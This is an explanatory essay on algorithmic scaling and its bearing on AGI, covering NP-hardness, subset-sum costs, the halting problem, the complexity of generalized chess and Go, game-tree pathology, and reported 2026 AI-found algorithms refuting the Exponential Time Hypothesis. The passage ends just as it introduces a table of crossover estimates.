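# Does any known algorithm fail to scale, and what would that mean for artificial general intelligence?

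## The 2008 challenge and four meanings of "scale"

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an answer, such as the schoolbook method for long division. Computer scientists say that an algorithm scales when it keeps working as its inputs grow. This idea is important in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many people who expect such a machine argue that the brain is a physical object that processes information, so some algorithm describes what it does, and a computer could run that algorithm, perhaps in a larger version. Sceptics answer that many algorithms do well on small problems and become hopeless on large ones.

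Most of this dispute appears in a short exchange of blog comments from 2008, under *My Childhood Role Model*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky drew a line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and extended it far to the right, towards things like a planet-sized brain. A commenter called Caledonian objected that this glossed over deep problems of knowledge and data processing, and that nobody could say what "smarter" was supposed to measure.

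Another commenter, Robin Z, granted much of the objection but thought the general claim still held. Robin Z argued that anyone who believes minds are physical has to regard the brain as a computing machine, massively parallel and specialised but not fundamentally more powerful than other computers. This argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that an ordinary programmable computer can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. On this view, intelligence is an algorithm, and an algorithm ought to extend to bigger problems. Robin Z invited the computer scientists present to "name any known information-processing algorithm which doesn't scale".

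Richard Kennaway answered, "Assuming P != NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem scales." An NP-hard problem is, roughly, one at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that some of those checkable problems cannot be solved quickly. Robin Z did not see how this answered the challenge, because known algorithms for NP-hard problems, though impractical, do scale in the sense that they run on inputs of any length given enough time. Robin Z wanted a problem whose size nobody could change, and could not think of one. Kennaway replied that the subject had been the feasibility of AI, and that exponential time and memory are available in mathematics but not in physics, so extra processors do not help.

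At this point Robin Z said that the two of them did not really disagree. Doubling the size of a brain might well take much more than double the processing. If the cost grew exponentially, each fixed addition would slow the machine by orders of magnitude, and superintelligent AI would be as dead as the perpetual motion machine. (Robin Z doubted that the cost grows so fast, since human brains already vary a good deal in size.)

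That is a large concession, though Robin Z had partly made it at the start by remarking that the obvious ways of enlarging a brain might be no better than bogosort, a joke algorithm that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The challenge is nearly unanswerable if "scale" means what Robin Z meant by it, but little follows from that.

### What people mean by the word

An algorithm scales in principle if it gives the right answer on inputs of any size, given unlimited time and memory. Robin Z used the word in this sense, and almost every textbook algorithm qualifies. Kennaway meant scaling in practice, which requires that the resources needed for larger inputs stay within what someone could have. This limit isn't sharp, because a government can afford more computing than a hobbyist, and computing gets cheaper.

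The difference matters less for AGI than for superintelligence. A machine that matched a human would need to run the brain's algorithm only at the size at which brains already run it. Only a machine well beyond the human level would need the algorithm to stay practical to run as it grew, which is why Robin Z's concession was about superintelligence.

Engineers who run data centres often say that a job scales if it finishes sooner on more machines. A job can scale in this sense and still fail to scale in practice. Suppose someone tries to find a secret key by testing every possibility. A thousand computers can share the work almost perfectly, each taking a thousandth of the keys. But every extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys, so in the same time a thousand computers can search keys only about ten bits longer than one computer can. Many brains working in parallel would likewise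 offset very little of an exponential growth in work, though an earlier comment in the 2008 thread had suggested that they might make up for it.

Finally, people who build AI systems ask whether more resources bring better results, often on tasks with no single right answer. A chess program that looks further ahead plays better, and a language model trained on more text gets better at predicting text. Kennaway also raised this when he complained that nothing in the history of AI had grown from toy problems to human level, apart from a few specialised feats such as computer chess. That was a claim about the research record in 2008, and theorems about running time could not have confirmed it or ruled out a later change.

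### Running time, P and NP

The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the input size n. Depending on the problem, n may count items, bits, variables or squares on a board. Unless they say otherwise, theorists give the running time for the worst case, the hardest input of each size. They also usually drop constant factors, so O(n^2) covers both an algorithm that takes n^2 steps and one that takes a million times as many.

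A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists use it as their formal stand-in for "tractable". But a polynomial algorithm can still be impractical. One that takes n^100 steps would need about 10^130 steps for an input of size 20. The polynomial algorithms people find for natural problems mostly have small powers, so this matters less in practice than it might seem.

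The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining up to three conditions with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true at once. Here is one with three variables and three clauses:

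- x or y or z
- not x, or not y, or z
- not x, or y, or not z

Three variables allow eight assignments. The first clause rules out only the assignment in which all three are false. The second rules out the one in which x and y are true and z is false, and the third rules out the one in which x and z are true and y is false. Five assignments remain, so the answer is yes, and anyone can check one of them, such as x false, y true and z true, by going through the clauses. Finding one is the hard part when there are many variables and thousands of clauses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious algorithm, which checks all 2^n assignments. For 200 variables, that is about 1.6 × 10^60 assignments.

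A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is NP-complete, and 3-SAT was one of the first identified. Kennaway's remark that failing to scale is "what makes them NP-hard" is slightly wrong, because the translations make these problems NP-hard, and the failure to scale is a consequence that depends on P ≠ NP.

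P ≠ NP also implies less than the exchange suggests. If it is true, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but one could still run in less than exponential time. For example, a running time of n^(log n), with the logarithm to base 2, outgrows every polynomial, yet at n = 200 it comes to about 4 × 10^17 steps, which a large computing cluster can manage. Getting from P ≠ NP to Kennaway's "exponential time is not available" requires a further assumption about how hard these problems are. The best-known such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026.

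### Slow algorithms and hard problems

Hardness is a property of a problem, while running time depends on the algorithm used to solve it. A slow algorithm is therefore no evidence that its problem is hard, since someone may find a faster one. Bogosort is extremely slow, but sorting is an easy problem. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, can sort the same lists with about n log n comparisons. Showing that a problem is hard requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every algorithm for it must take at least a certain number of steps.

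Some lower bounds are unconditional, meaning that they rest on no unproved assumption. Sorting by comparisons has such a bound, with a very short proof. A list of n different items can start out in n! orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to tell all of them apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it removes at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and reducing that number to one takes at least 62 halvings, so no comparison-based algorithm, including any invented in the future, can sort every list of 20 items with 61 comparisons.

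Even this bound covers only algorithms that learn about the items by comparing them in pairs. If the items are whole numbers of limited size, a program can sort them into numbered bins by their digits, and the bound doesn't apply. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this example to argue that people apply hardness results where the required conditions don't hold.

The useful lower bounds for NP-hard problems hold only if an assumption such as P ≠ NP is true. Kennaway stated this condition, but it is easy to omit when repeating the claim.

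### What the costs come to

Robin Z's own example, subset-sum, is a good test. The input is a list of n whole numbers and a target, and the question is whether some of the numbers add up exactly to the target. For example, the list 4, 11, 17, 23, 30, 38 can make 58 (11 + 17 + 30) but not 60. Subset-sum is related to practical problems. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) points out that when n is small, the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable load within a weight limit, reduces to subset-sum.

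Trying every subset takes about 2^n steps. In 1974 Horowitz and Sahni found a method, known as meet-in-the-middle, that takes roughly the square root of that. It splits the list in half and writes down every total each half can produce, which gives two lists of 2^(n/2) totals. It then sorts both lists and runs through them from opposite ends, looking for a pair that adds up to the target. Sorting contributes a factor of about n, which gives the n × 2^(n/2) that Robin Z quoted.

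The table lists this alongside merge sort and bogosort. A random shuffle of n different items has one chance in n! of coming out sorted, so bogosort needs n! shuffles on average, each taking about n steps.

| Method | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort, n × log n | 86 | 282 | 664 | 1,529 |
| Subset-sum, n × 2^(n/2) | 20,480 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^32 |
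| Bogosort, n × n! | 4.9 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^66 | 9.3 × 10^159 | 1.6 × 10^377 |

Training runs for large AI models give a sense of how much computation somebody could pay for. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with nearly 10^27 calculations, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026). A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, puts another large model of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27. The Astra run used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). A step in a subset-sum search differs from a multiplication in a neural network, but the gaps in the table are so wide that the difference hardly matters.

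With 10^27 steps, merge sort could order about 10^25 items, far more than anyone has to sort. Bogosort could put 25 playing cards in order but would probably run out of steps on 26. Subset-sum falls in between. A list of 100 numbers takes about a ten-billionth of the steps, and the limit is around 164 numbers. A list of 200 would take as much computation as about 250,000 such training runs.

Memory would run out sooner, because at 164 numbers the two lists of totals would have about 5 × 10^24 entries each. A later version by Schroeppel and Shamir needs only about 2^(n/4) entries, some 2 × 10^12 here, and takes roughly the same time. Kennaway's remark about exponential memory was correct but incomplete, because the exponent can be small enough to keep memory manageable at the sizes where time is the limit.

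Doubling the budget adds only about two numbers to the longest affordable list. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, it would add four to five numbers a year, so lists of 200 would come within a single budget after about eight years and lists of 400 after more than fifty. Robin Z and Kennaway were therefore both right, since one can always increase n but not by much.

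Better algorithms can move the limit too. In 2008, Robin Z called n × 2^(n/2) the best known running time, and its exponent remained the best known until October 2026. In a paper dated 4 October, OpenAI reduced the running time to 2^(0.49n). Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently reached an exponent of 1/2 − 1/450,000 by a different method. These results answered a question that had been open for decades, but they change the table very little. At n = 200, going from 2^(n/2) to 2^(0.49n) divides the count by four, before any overhead. Li and Ye's exponent would halve the count only for a list of 450,000 numbers.

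The usual notation hides overhead. Suppose one algorithm takes a million times n^2 steps and another takes 2^(n/2). The exponential algorithm is faster until n reaches 64, and the polynomial one is faster from then on. Computer scientists call the size where this switch happens the crossover point. It is low in this example, but in other cases it may be larger than any input anyone could write down, and a bound on growth alone isn't enough to tell which. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) raises this question about one of the autumn's celebrated results.

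### Typical inputs and approximate answers

The subset-sum figures so far are all for the worst case, and most lists are easier. For randomly chosen numbers, *Subset Balancing and Generalized Subset Sum via Lattices* (2026) cites algorithms that take about 2^(0.283n) steps, under heuristic assumptions that researchers consider reasonable. A typical list of 200 numbers would then take about 10^17 steps, roughly what the table gives for a worst-case list of 100. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but the longest list that is practical to solve is nearly twice as long.

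In everyday software, an algorithm's typical speed can matter more than its worst case. Quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it around a chosen item and then sorting the two parts, takes about n^2 steps on unlucky lists of n items. Merge sort has a better worst case, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that programmers often prefer quicksort because it is usually faster.

One can also accept an approximate answer. A person packing a van wants a good load and rarely cares whether it is provably the best. For the version of subset-sum where the goal is the largest total not exceeding the target, known algorithms get within 1 per cent of the best total in polynomial time. For some other problems, even getting within a fixed percentage of the best answer is NP-hard.

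Kennaway's answer to the challenge therefore applies to an algorithm that must solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly, at sizes well beyond what is practical to compute. Kennaway thought intelligence probably does not require this, and gave a good reason: intelligent beings exist, and nobody supposes that their brains solve NP-hard problems in this sense. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson making a similar point about machines that surpass people. If P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits brains as well, and to outdo humans a machine would only need rules of thumb less imperfect than the ones evolution gave us. Such rules may still be hard to find or need a lot of computation to run, but P ≠ NP alone is a poor argument against AGI.

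### Lookup tables and the halting problem

Robin Z could not think of a case in which n is stuck. There are at least two candidates.

A lookup table stores an answer for every input up to some fixed size. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't help with 13 × 13, so as a method for multiplying whole numbers it fails to scale even in principle. On the usual definition, an algorithm for a problem has to handle all of the problem's inputs, so the table is an algorithm only for multiplication up to 12. But then every algorithm scales in principle by definition, and we can't conclude anything about brains from that. The brain might still be a device that works only up to a certain size.

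People answer sentences they have never met before, so they must be using a more compact method than a lookup table, one that covers new cases. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, and no physical object could hold a separate entry for each. We would need evidence to know how far beyond familiar sizes people's method works. Multiplication scales by the schoolbook method, so the printed multiplication table shows only that a problem with unlimited methods can also have a limited one.

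The halting problem is a more serious obstacle. The task is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. The usual proof supposes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to build a new program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs the algorithm to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the algorithm predicts that it would halt, D loops for ever, and otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly if the algorithm predicts that it will not, so the algorithm is wrong about at least one case. The proof needs no assumption about P and NP, and it holds even with unlimited time and memory.

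The two candidates are related. There are finitely many programs of up to 1,000 characters that take no input, so a correct table of answers exists for them, even if nobody knows what is in it. The same is true for every other length. But no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length. This is about as close as a problem can come to one in which n cannot grow.

But the halting problem does not meet Robin Z's challenge to name an algorithm that fails to scale, because no algorithm solves it in general. It would count against building a mind only if human minds could do what Turing proved programs cannot, and there is no good evidence that they can. A short program can search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. A person who could solve the halting problem in general could look at that program and say at once whether the conjecture was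 true. Mathematicians have to work on conjectures one at a time, and sometimes they fail.

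## Perfect play in chess and Go on boards of any size

Kennaway's answer to the 2008 challenge holds only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Chess provides an answer that does not depend on P ≠ NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can determine who wins from every position on boards of every size. Their proof uses no unproved assumption, so the autumn 2026 results that overturned several hardness assumptions do not affect it.

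Ordinary chess has only one board size, so Fraenkel and Lichtenstein extended the game to an n × n board. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, explain that each side still has one king, while the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens increase with n. The problem is to determine, from any arrangement of these pieces, who can force checkmate. This version leaves out the rule that ends a game as a draw after a long stretch without progress.

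A "yes" answer to a 3-SAT question has a short certificate. A winning strategy in chess is much larger because it needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make, then to every reply after that. Fraenkel (2009), in *Combinatorial Games*, compared the two kinds of problem to an autopsy and surgery.

A simple algorithm finds perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n^2) arrangements, and twice as many positions counting whose turn it is. A computer can list them all, mark the checkmates as lost for the player to move, and then work backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the unmarked ones are draws. In principle this works on a board of any size, but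 the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of squares.

### Why no shortcut exists

The class EXPTIME contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it belongs to the class and that a computer can translate every other problem in the class into a chess position in polynomial time.

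The difficulty is fitting an exponentially long computation onto a board of moderate size. A record of the computation would be an enormous table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. But two players can argue about the table without writing it down. White claims that the final answer is "yes". In a simple kind of computer, a cell's content depends on only three cells at the previous step, so White has to state contents for those three that would produce the claimed answer. Black challenges one of them, and White defends it in the same way, with claims about the step before that. Eventually they reach the first row, which contains the input, and can check who was right.

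If the answer really is "yes", White wins by telling the truth. If it isn't, at least one of White's three claims is false in each round, and Black wins by always challenging a false one. The players only need to track the current claim and its place in the table. A row number as large as 2^100 takes about 100 binary digits, so the position stays small even though the game may last for 2^100 rounds.

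Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra devised games that can encode arguments of this kind. In one, Peek, a box contains a stack of plates with holes in them. The players take turns sliding their own plates in or out, and the first to line up a hole through the whole stack wins. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that imitate a game from the same family. Blocked pieces fill most of the board. A rook on one of two squares acts as a switch, opening one corridor for a queen and closing another. A player who strays from the intended moves loses.

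So far this shows only that chess is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems in EXPTIME have no fast solution. The proof is much like Turing's proof about halting. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program, n characters long, and runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps. If the program finishes with an answer, D gives the opposite one, and otherwise D answers "no". D takes exponential time.

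Suppose some program Q always gave the same answers as D, but in polynomial time. We could add meaningless comments to Q until its text was so long that 2^n exceeded Q's running time. Given this text, D would run Q to the end and give the opposite answer, so Q and D would disagree. Q therefore cannot exist. But if chess had a polynomial-time algorithm, we could build Q by translating D's question into a chess position and solving it. Chess therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm.

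The theorem is about the worst case. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) notes that the hard positions are specially constructed, and that deciding who wins from the opening position might be easier. It is easier in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board and cannot draw. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is hard, but John Nash found a short proof that the first player can always win from an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra piece never hurts. The proof does not show what the winning moves are.

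Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did not investigate whether their positions could arise in play, though they remarked that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from any reasonable start.

### How the rules change the result

Real chess games cannot go on for ever. Under the current rules, as described in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and after seventy-five the draw is automatic unless the last move gives checkmate. If we generalize this rule to an n × n board with a limit that grows as a power of n, the length of a whole game is bounded by a polynomial in n, because the players eventually run out of captures and pawn moves.

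That puts chess in a lower class, PSPACE, which contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A program can search a short game one line at a time and store only the current line, though the search may still take exponential time. However, nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem outside P, so the proof that chess is intractable again depends on an assumption, P ≠ PSPACE. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP, and few researchers doubt it. Still, the unconditional theorem applies to chess without a draw rule that tournament players use.

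Forbidding repeated positions, by contrast, makes every game finite but can make the winner harder to determine, because the players must keep track of which positions have already occurred. The table uses the classification in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026). EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it includes all of EXPTIME.

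| Game | Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | No limit on length | No position may recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Chess | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | not a usual rule | EXPTIME-complete (Japanese rules) | open (Chinese rules) |

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In a position called a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The basic ko rule, which Japanese players use, forbids only the immediate recapture, so play can still cycle when there are three kos on the board. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) showed that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, using a construction without kos. In 1983 J. M. Robson used kos to prove that Go under the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete.

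Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier board position. Robson's general method for games with such a rule works for chess and checkers but not for Go, and the complexity of Go under these rules stayed open for more than forty years. Bläser and Czerner have now shown that a version of the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and that legal play can reach the hard positions. In their version, the input includes the current position and the game's history, given as a small circuit that computes whether a given position has already occurred. The complexity is still unknown when the input is a position without a history.

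### Boards of a fixed size

None of this applies to the 8×8 board, because a statement about how the required computation grows with n puts no limit on the computation required at n = 8. The 8×8 board has finitely many positions, so the backwards method would finish after a fixed number of steps, and in theory a table could hold all the answers.

The number of positions does not prove that ordinary 8×8 chess is hard, either. Fraenkel made this point in a 2006 article with the game of nim, in which players take any number of objects from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last object wins. Moderately large games of nim have more possible moves than chess, but there is an easy way to play perfectly. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, as with heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), the player to move loses against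 correct play. Chess could conceivably have a similar trick, though nobody has found one.

Without a trick, solving a game takes an enormous search. The largest such effort up to its time began in 1989 and ended with *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), which reported that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the team avoided nearly all of them by working from both ends, much as Horowitz and Sahni did for subset-sum. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 3.9 × 10^13 in all. They then searched about 10^14 positions forwards from the start, until the lines of play reached positions in this database.

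Much of the saving came from alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes it. If each position has b legal moves and the program looks d moves ahead, a full search examines about b^d positions, while alpha-beta examines about b^(d/2) in the best case.

Faster computers also helped. The team spent seven years computing the databases for up to eight pieces, finished them in 1996, and then stopped because the rest still looked too hard. When they restarted in 2001, they repeated those seven years of work in a month.

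They solved checkers only "weakly", meaning that their program never loses from the starting position, but they did not compute the result of every possible position. Takizawa (2023) did the same for Othello in *Othello is Solved*. Othello has about 10^28 positions and is also a draw.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. In checkers, they examined about one position in 3.6 million. If a proof for chess examined the same fraction, it would have to cover at least 10^33 positions, a million times the number of calculations in the training of GPT-6 Astra. The fraction might well be smaller in a larger game, so a proof may come sooner than this suggests. However, that proof would not cover chess on a 9×9 board.

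### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Strong chess programs play without having solved the game. They use a procedure called minimax, which looks some way ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and then works backwards as though the estimates were correct. One would expect deeper search to improve play, and in chess it does. Faster hardware that allowed deeper search was a major reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

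Around 1980, Dana Nau and others found games in which minimax chooses worse moves the further ahead it looks. Researchers call this game-tree pathology. Unlike in the failures described so far, extra computation is available and the program uses it, but the results get worse.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical game where every position offers two moves and the values of the two resulting positions are independent. Suppose that 61.8 per cent of positions are wins for the player to move (this proportion stays the same at every level, because 1 − 0.618^2 = 0.618), and that the program misjudges one in ten of the positions where its search stops, whatever the depth. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program will mistake it for a win if it misjudges either of them, which happens 19 per cent of the time. The error rate for won positions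 falls to about 7 per cent at this step, but that is not enough to compensate. Overall, the program is wrong 12 per cent of the time when it looks one move ahead, 14 per cent at two moves, 16 at three and 19 at four.

Real games mostly lack these features. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little resemblance between neighbouring positions, and evaluations that take only a few distinct values. Chess has many moves per position, but a player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead a move later, and chess programs use many distinct values to evaluate positions. Even so, Nau's group found pathology in certain sub-games of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of sowing seeds into pits.

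Where in the tree a game can end also matters. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluation functions. Play was pathological when the program could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise them at various levels. In chess, checkmate can occur at almost any depth, and a program that finds one doesn't have to rely on an estimate.

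### Learned evaluation and the price of strength

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns its estimates by playing against itself. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how a neural network estimates the current position's value and assigns a probability to each move. A tree search then uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore, focusing mostly on moves that look promising. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guides the next searches.

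Researchers measure the strength of such programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of winning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards of several sizes. Until play was nearly perfect, ratings rose with the logarithm of training computation, so each doubling added about the same number of points. A program with twice the training computation of its opponent won roughly two games in three, a lead of about 120 points, and the gain was similar on all the boards. A program with less training could make up the difference by searching more at each move.

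*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same logarithmic growth in Connect Four and Pentago. These are all small games, and the number of points per doubling may differ in chess or Go.

Whether this counts as good scaling depends partly on the units. In Elo points the returns look poor, since each equal gain takes twice as much computation as the one before. But because each doubling gives odds of two to one, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow roughly in proportion to the computation.

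In the Hex experiments, the training time needed to reach near-perfect play grew about exponentially with the width of the board. A 9×9 board took just under three hours on a single graphics card, but a somewhat wider board would take far longer. This is a measurement on small boards and doesn't follow from the theorem about chess.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem rules out efficient perfect play on boards of every size, but people do not play perfectly either, so a program can beat the best of them without perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's group built, and a rematch in 1994 ended early because he was ill. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, eleven years before its makers proved what result perfect play leads to.

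## Satisfiability and route planning: theory and practice disagree in both directions

Programs for satisfiability and route planning often find answers that are provably the best, although these problems are NP-hard. The standard problem in route planning is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. In 2006 a team proved that it had found the shortest trip through 85,900 points. Theoretical advances, in turn, may not help in practice. In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than most theorists had thought possible, but these algorithms have been proved faster only for formulas too long to write down.

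### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A simple algorithm for 3-SAT does slightly better than trying all 2^n assignments. A clause with three variables rules out one of their eight combinations of values, so the algorithm can pick a clause, try the other seven, simplify the formula and repeat. This takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91^n. By 2020 the best algorithms needed about 1.31^n. For 200 variables, that reduces the search from 1.6 × 10^60 steps, which is infeasible, to roughly 3 × 10^23, which is within the amount of computation used in a large AI training run.

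In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. If it is true, no algorithm can reduce the base of the exponential below some number greater than 1.

A stronger version concerns k-SAT, in which each clause joins up to k conditions. The known algorithms got slower as k increased, and under the strong version, no single base below 2 works for every k. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, did not believe it. In an interview reproduced by Mediafax, he recalled that Impagliazzo called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because it was meant to provoke thought.

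Theorists mainly used ETH to show that other problems are hard. For example, a computer can translate a 3-SAT formula into a map-colouring problem of about the same size, so a much faster way to colour maps with three colours would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. (Any two regions of these maps may be neighbours.) If a translation squares the size of the problem, the bound is weaker, with √n in the exponent instead of n. The strong version of ETH even gave bounds for easy problems, such as counting the edits that separate two texts of length n. The textbook method takes about n^2 steps, and in 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a method taking n^1.99 steps would contradict the strong version.

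### How the disproof works

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved ETH on 16 October 2026, and that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the core of its own disproof the same day. Both companies announced their results on 26 October, with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but that bound still refutes ETH.

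Both algorithms count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Brunner and colleagues give the running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, but extremely slowly. For any ε > 0, the exponent is below εn once n is large enough, so ETH is false. The strong version is also false, because the algorithms work for every fixed clause length.

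*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example, the two clauses "x or y" and "y or z". For each of the eight assignments, the method gives each clause a score of 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, then multiplies the two scores. The products add up to five, the number of satisfying assignments. Four of these have y true, and one has y false and both x and z true.

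If the clauses had no variable in common, we could count the solutions of each one separately and multiply. For 100 variables in two independent groups of 50, this means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. The clauses in the example share the variable y, which prevents this, so the algorithm replaces y in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T) × y + T × z, where T is an adjustable number. The clause is unchanged at T = 0 and becomes "z or z" at T = 1, which splits the problem into two parts, with three solutions and one solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3.

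For values of T in between, the total is a polynomial in T, in this case 5 − 2T, although it doesn't count anything. The value and slope at one point determine a straight line, so the algorithm can use the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1, where the problem splits, to calculate the value 5 at T = 0, where the problem doesn't split.

Large formulas do not split so neatly, so the full method divides the variables into groups and lets each group affect the others only through a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true. It must try every combination of these summaries, and it also needs slopes, slopes of slopes and so on at several values of T. Smaller groups take less time to search but need more summaries. Most of the difficulty in the proof is keeping the number of steps for all of these tasks well below 2^n at once.

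OpenAI's sharpest bound comes from another method, which turns the formula into a network of tables and combines them. Anthropic's algorithm also works on such a network, and the √log n comes from its recursion. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, each level of the recursion squares the number of tables, K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise K to the fourth power. After many levels, the exponent shrinks by a factor of about √log K. If K starts at ten, shrinking the exponent a thousandfold would take ten halvings, and K would grow to a number with more than a million digits.

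### When the new algorithms would pay

GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that the new approach beats naive search starting at about 10 million variables. The article gives no derivation, but the figure probably comes from setting the constant hidden by the O in the bound to one and comparing e^(n·ln ln n/√ln n) with 2^n. The two are equal at n = e^16, or about 8.9 million.

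The proofs don't support a constant that small, and the crossover point is very sensitive to it. Dias and Lima take the running time to be 2^(C·n·ln ln n/√ln n) and find that it beats the 2^n of naive search only beyond about 10^32 variables if C is 2, and beyond 10^126 if C is 3. Naive search is also a weak baseline. Even on the optimistic curve behind the 10 million figure, the algorithm would beat the older 1.31^n algorithms only well beyond 10^200 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

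The estimates in the table use the actual constants. The first row is from Dias and Lima, and the others are from *Lowered crossover points*, which also improved Anthropic's algorithm.
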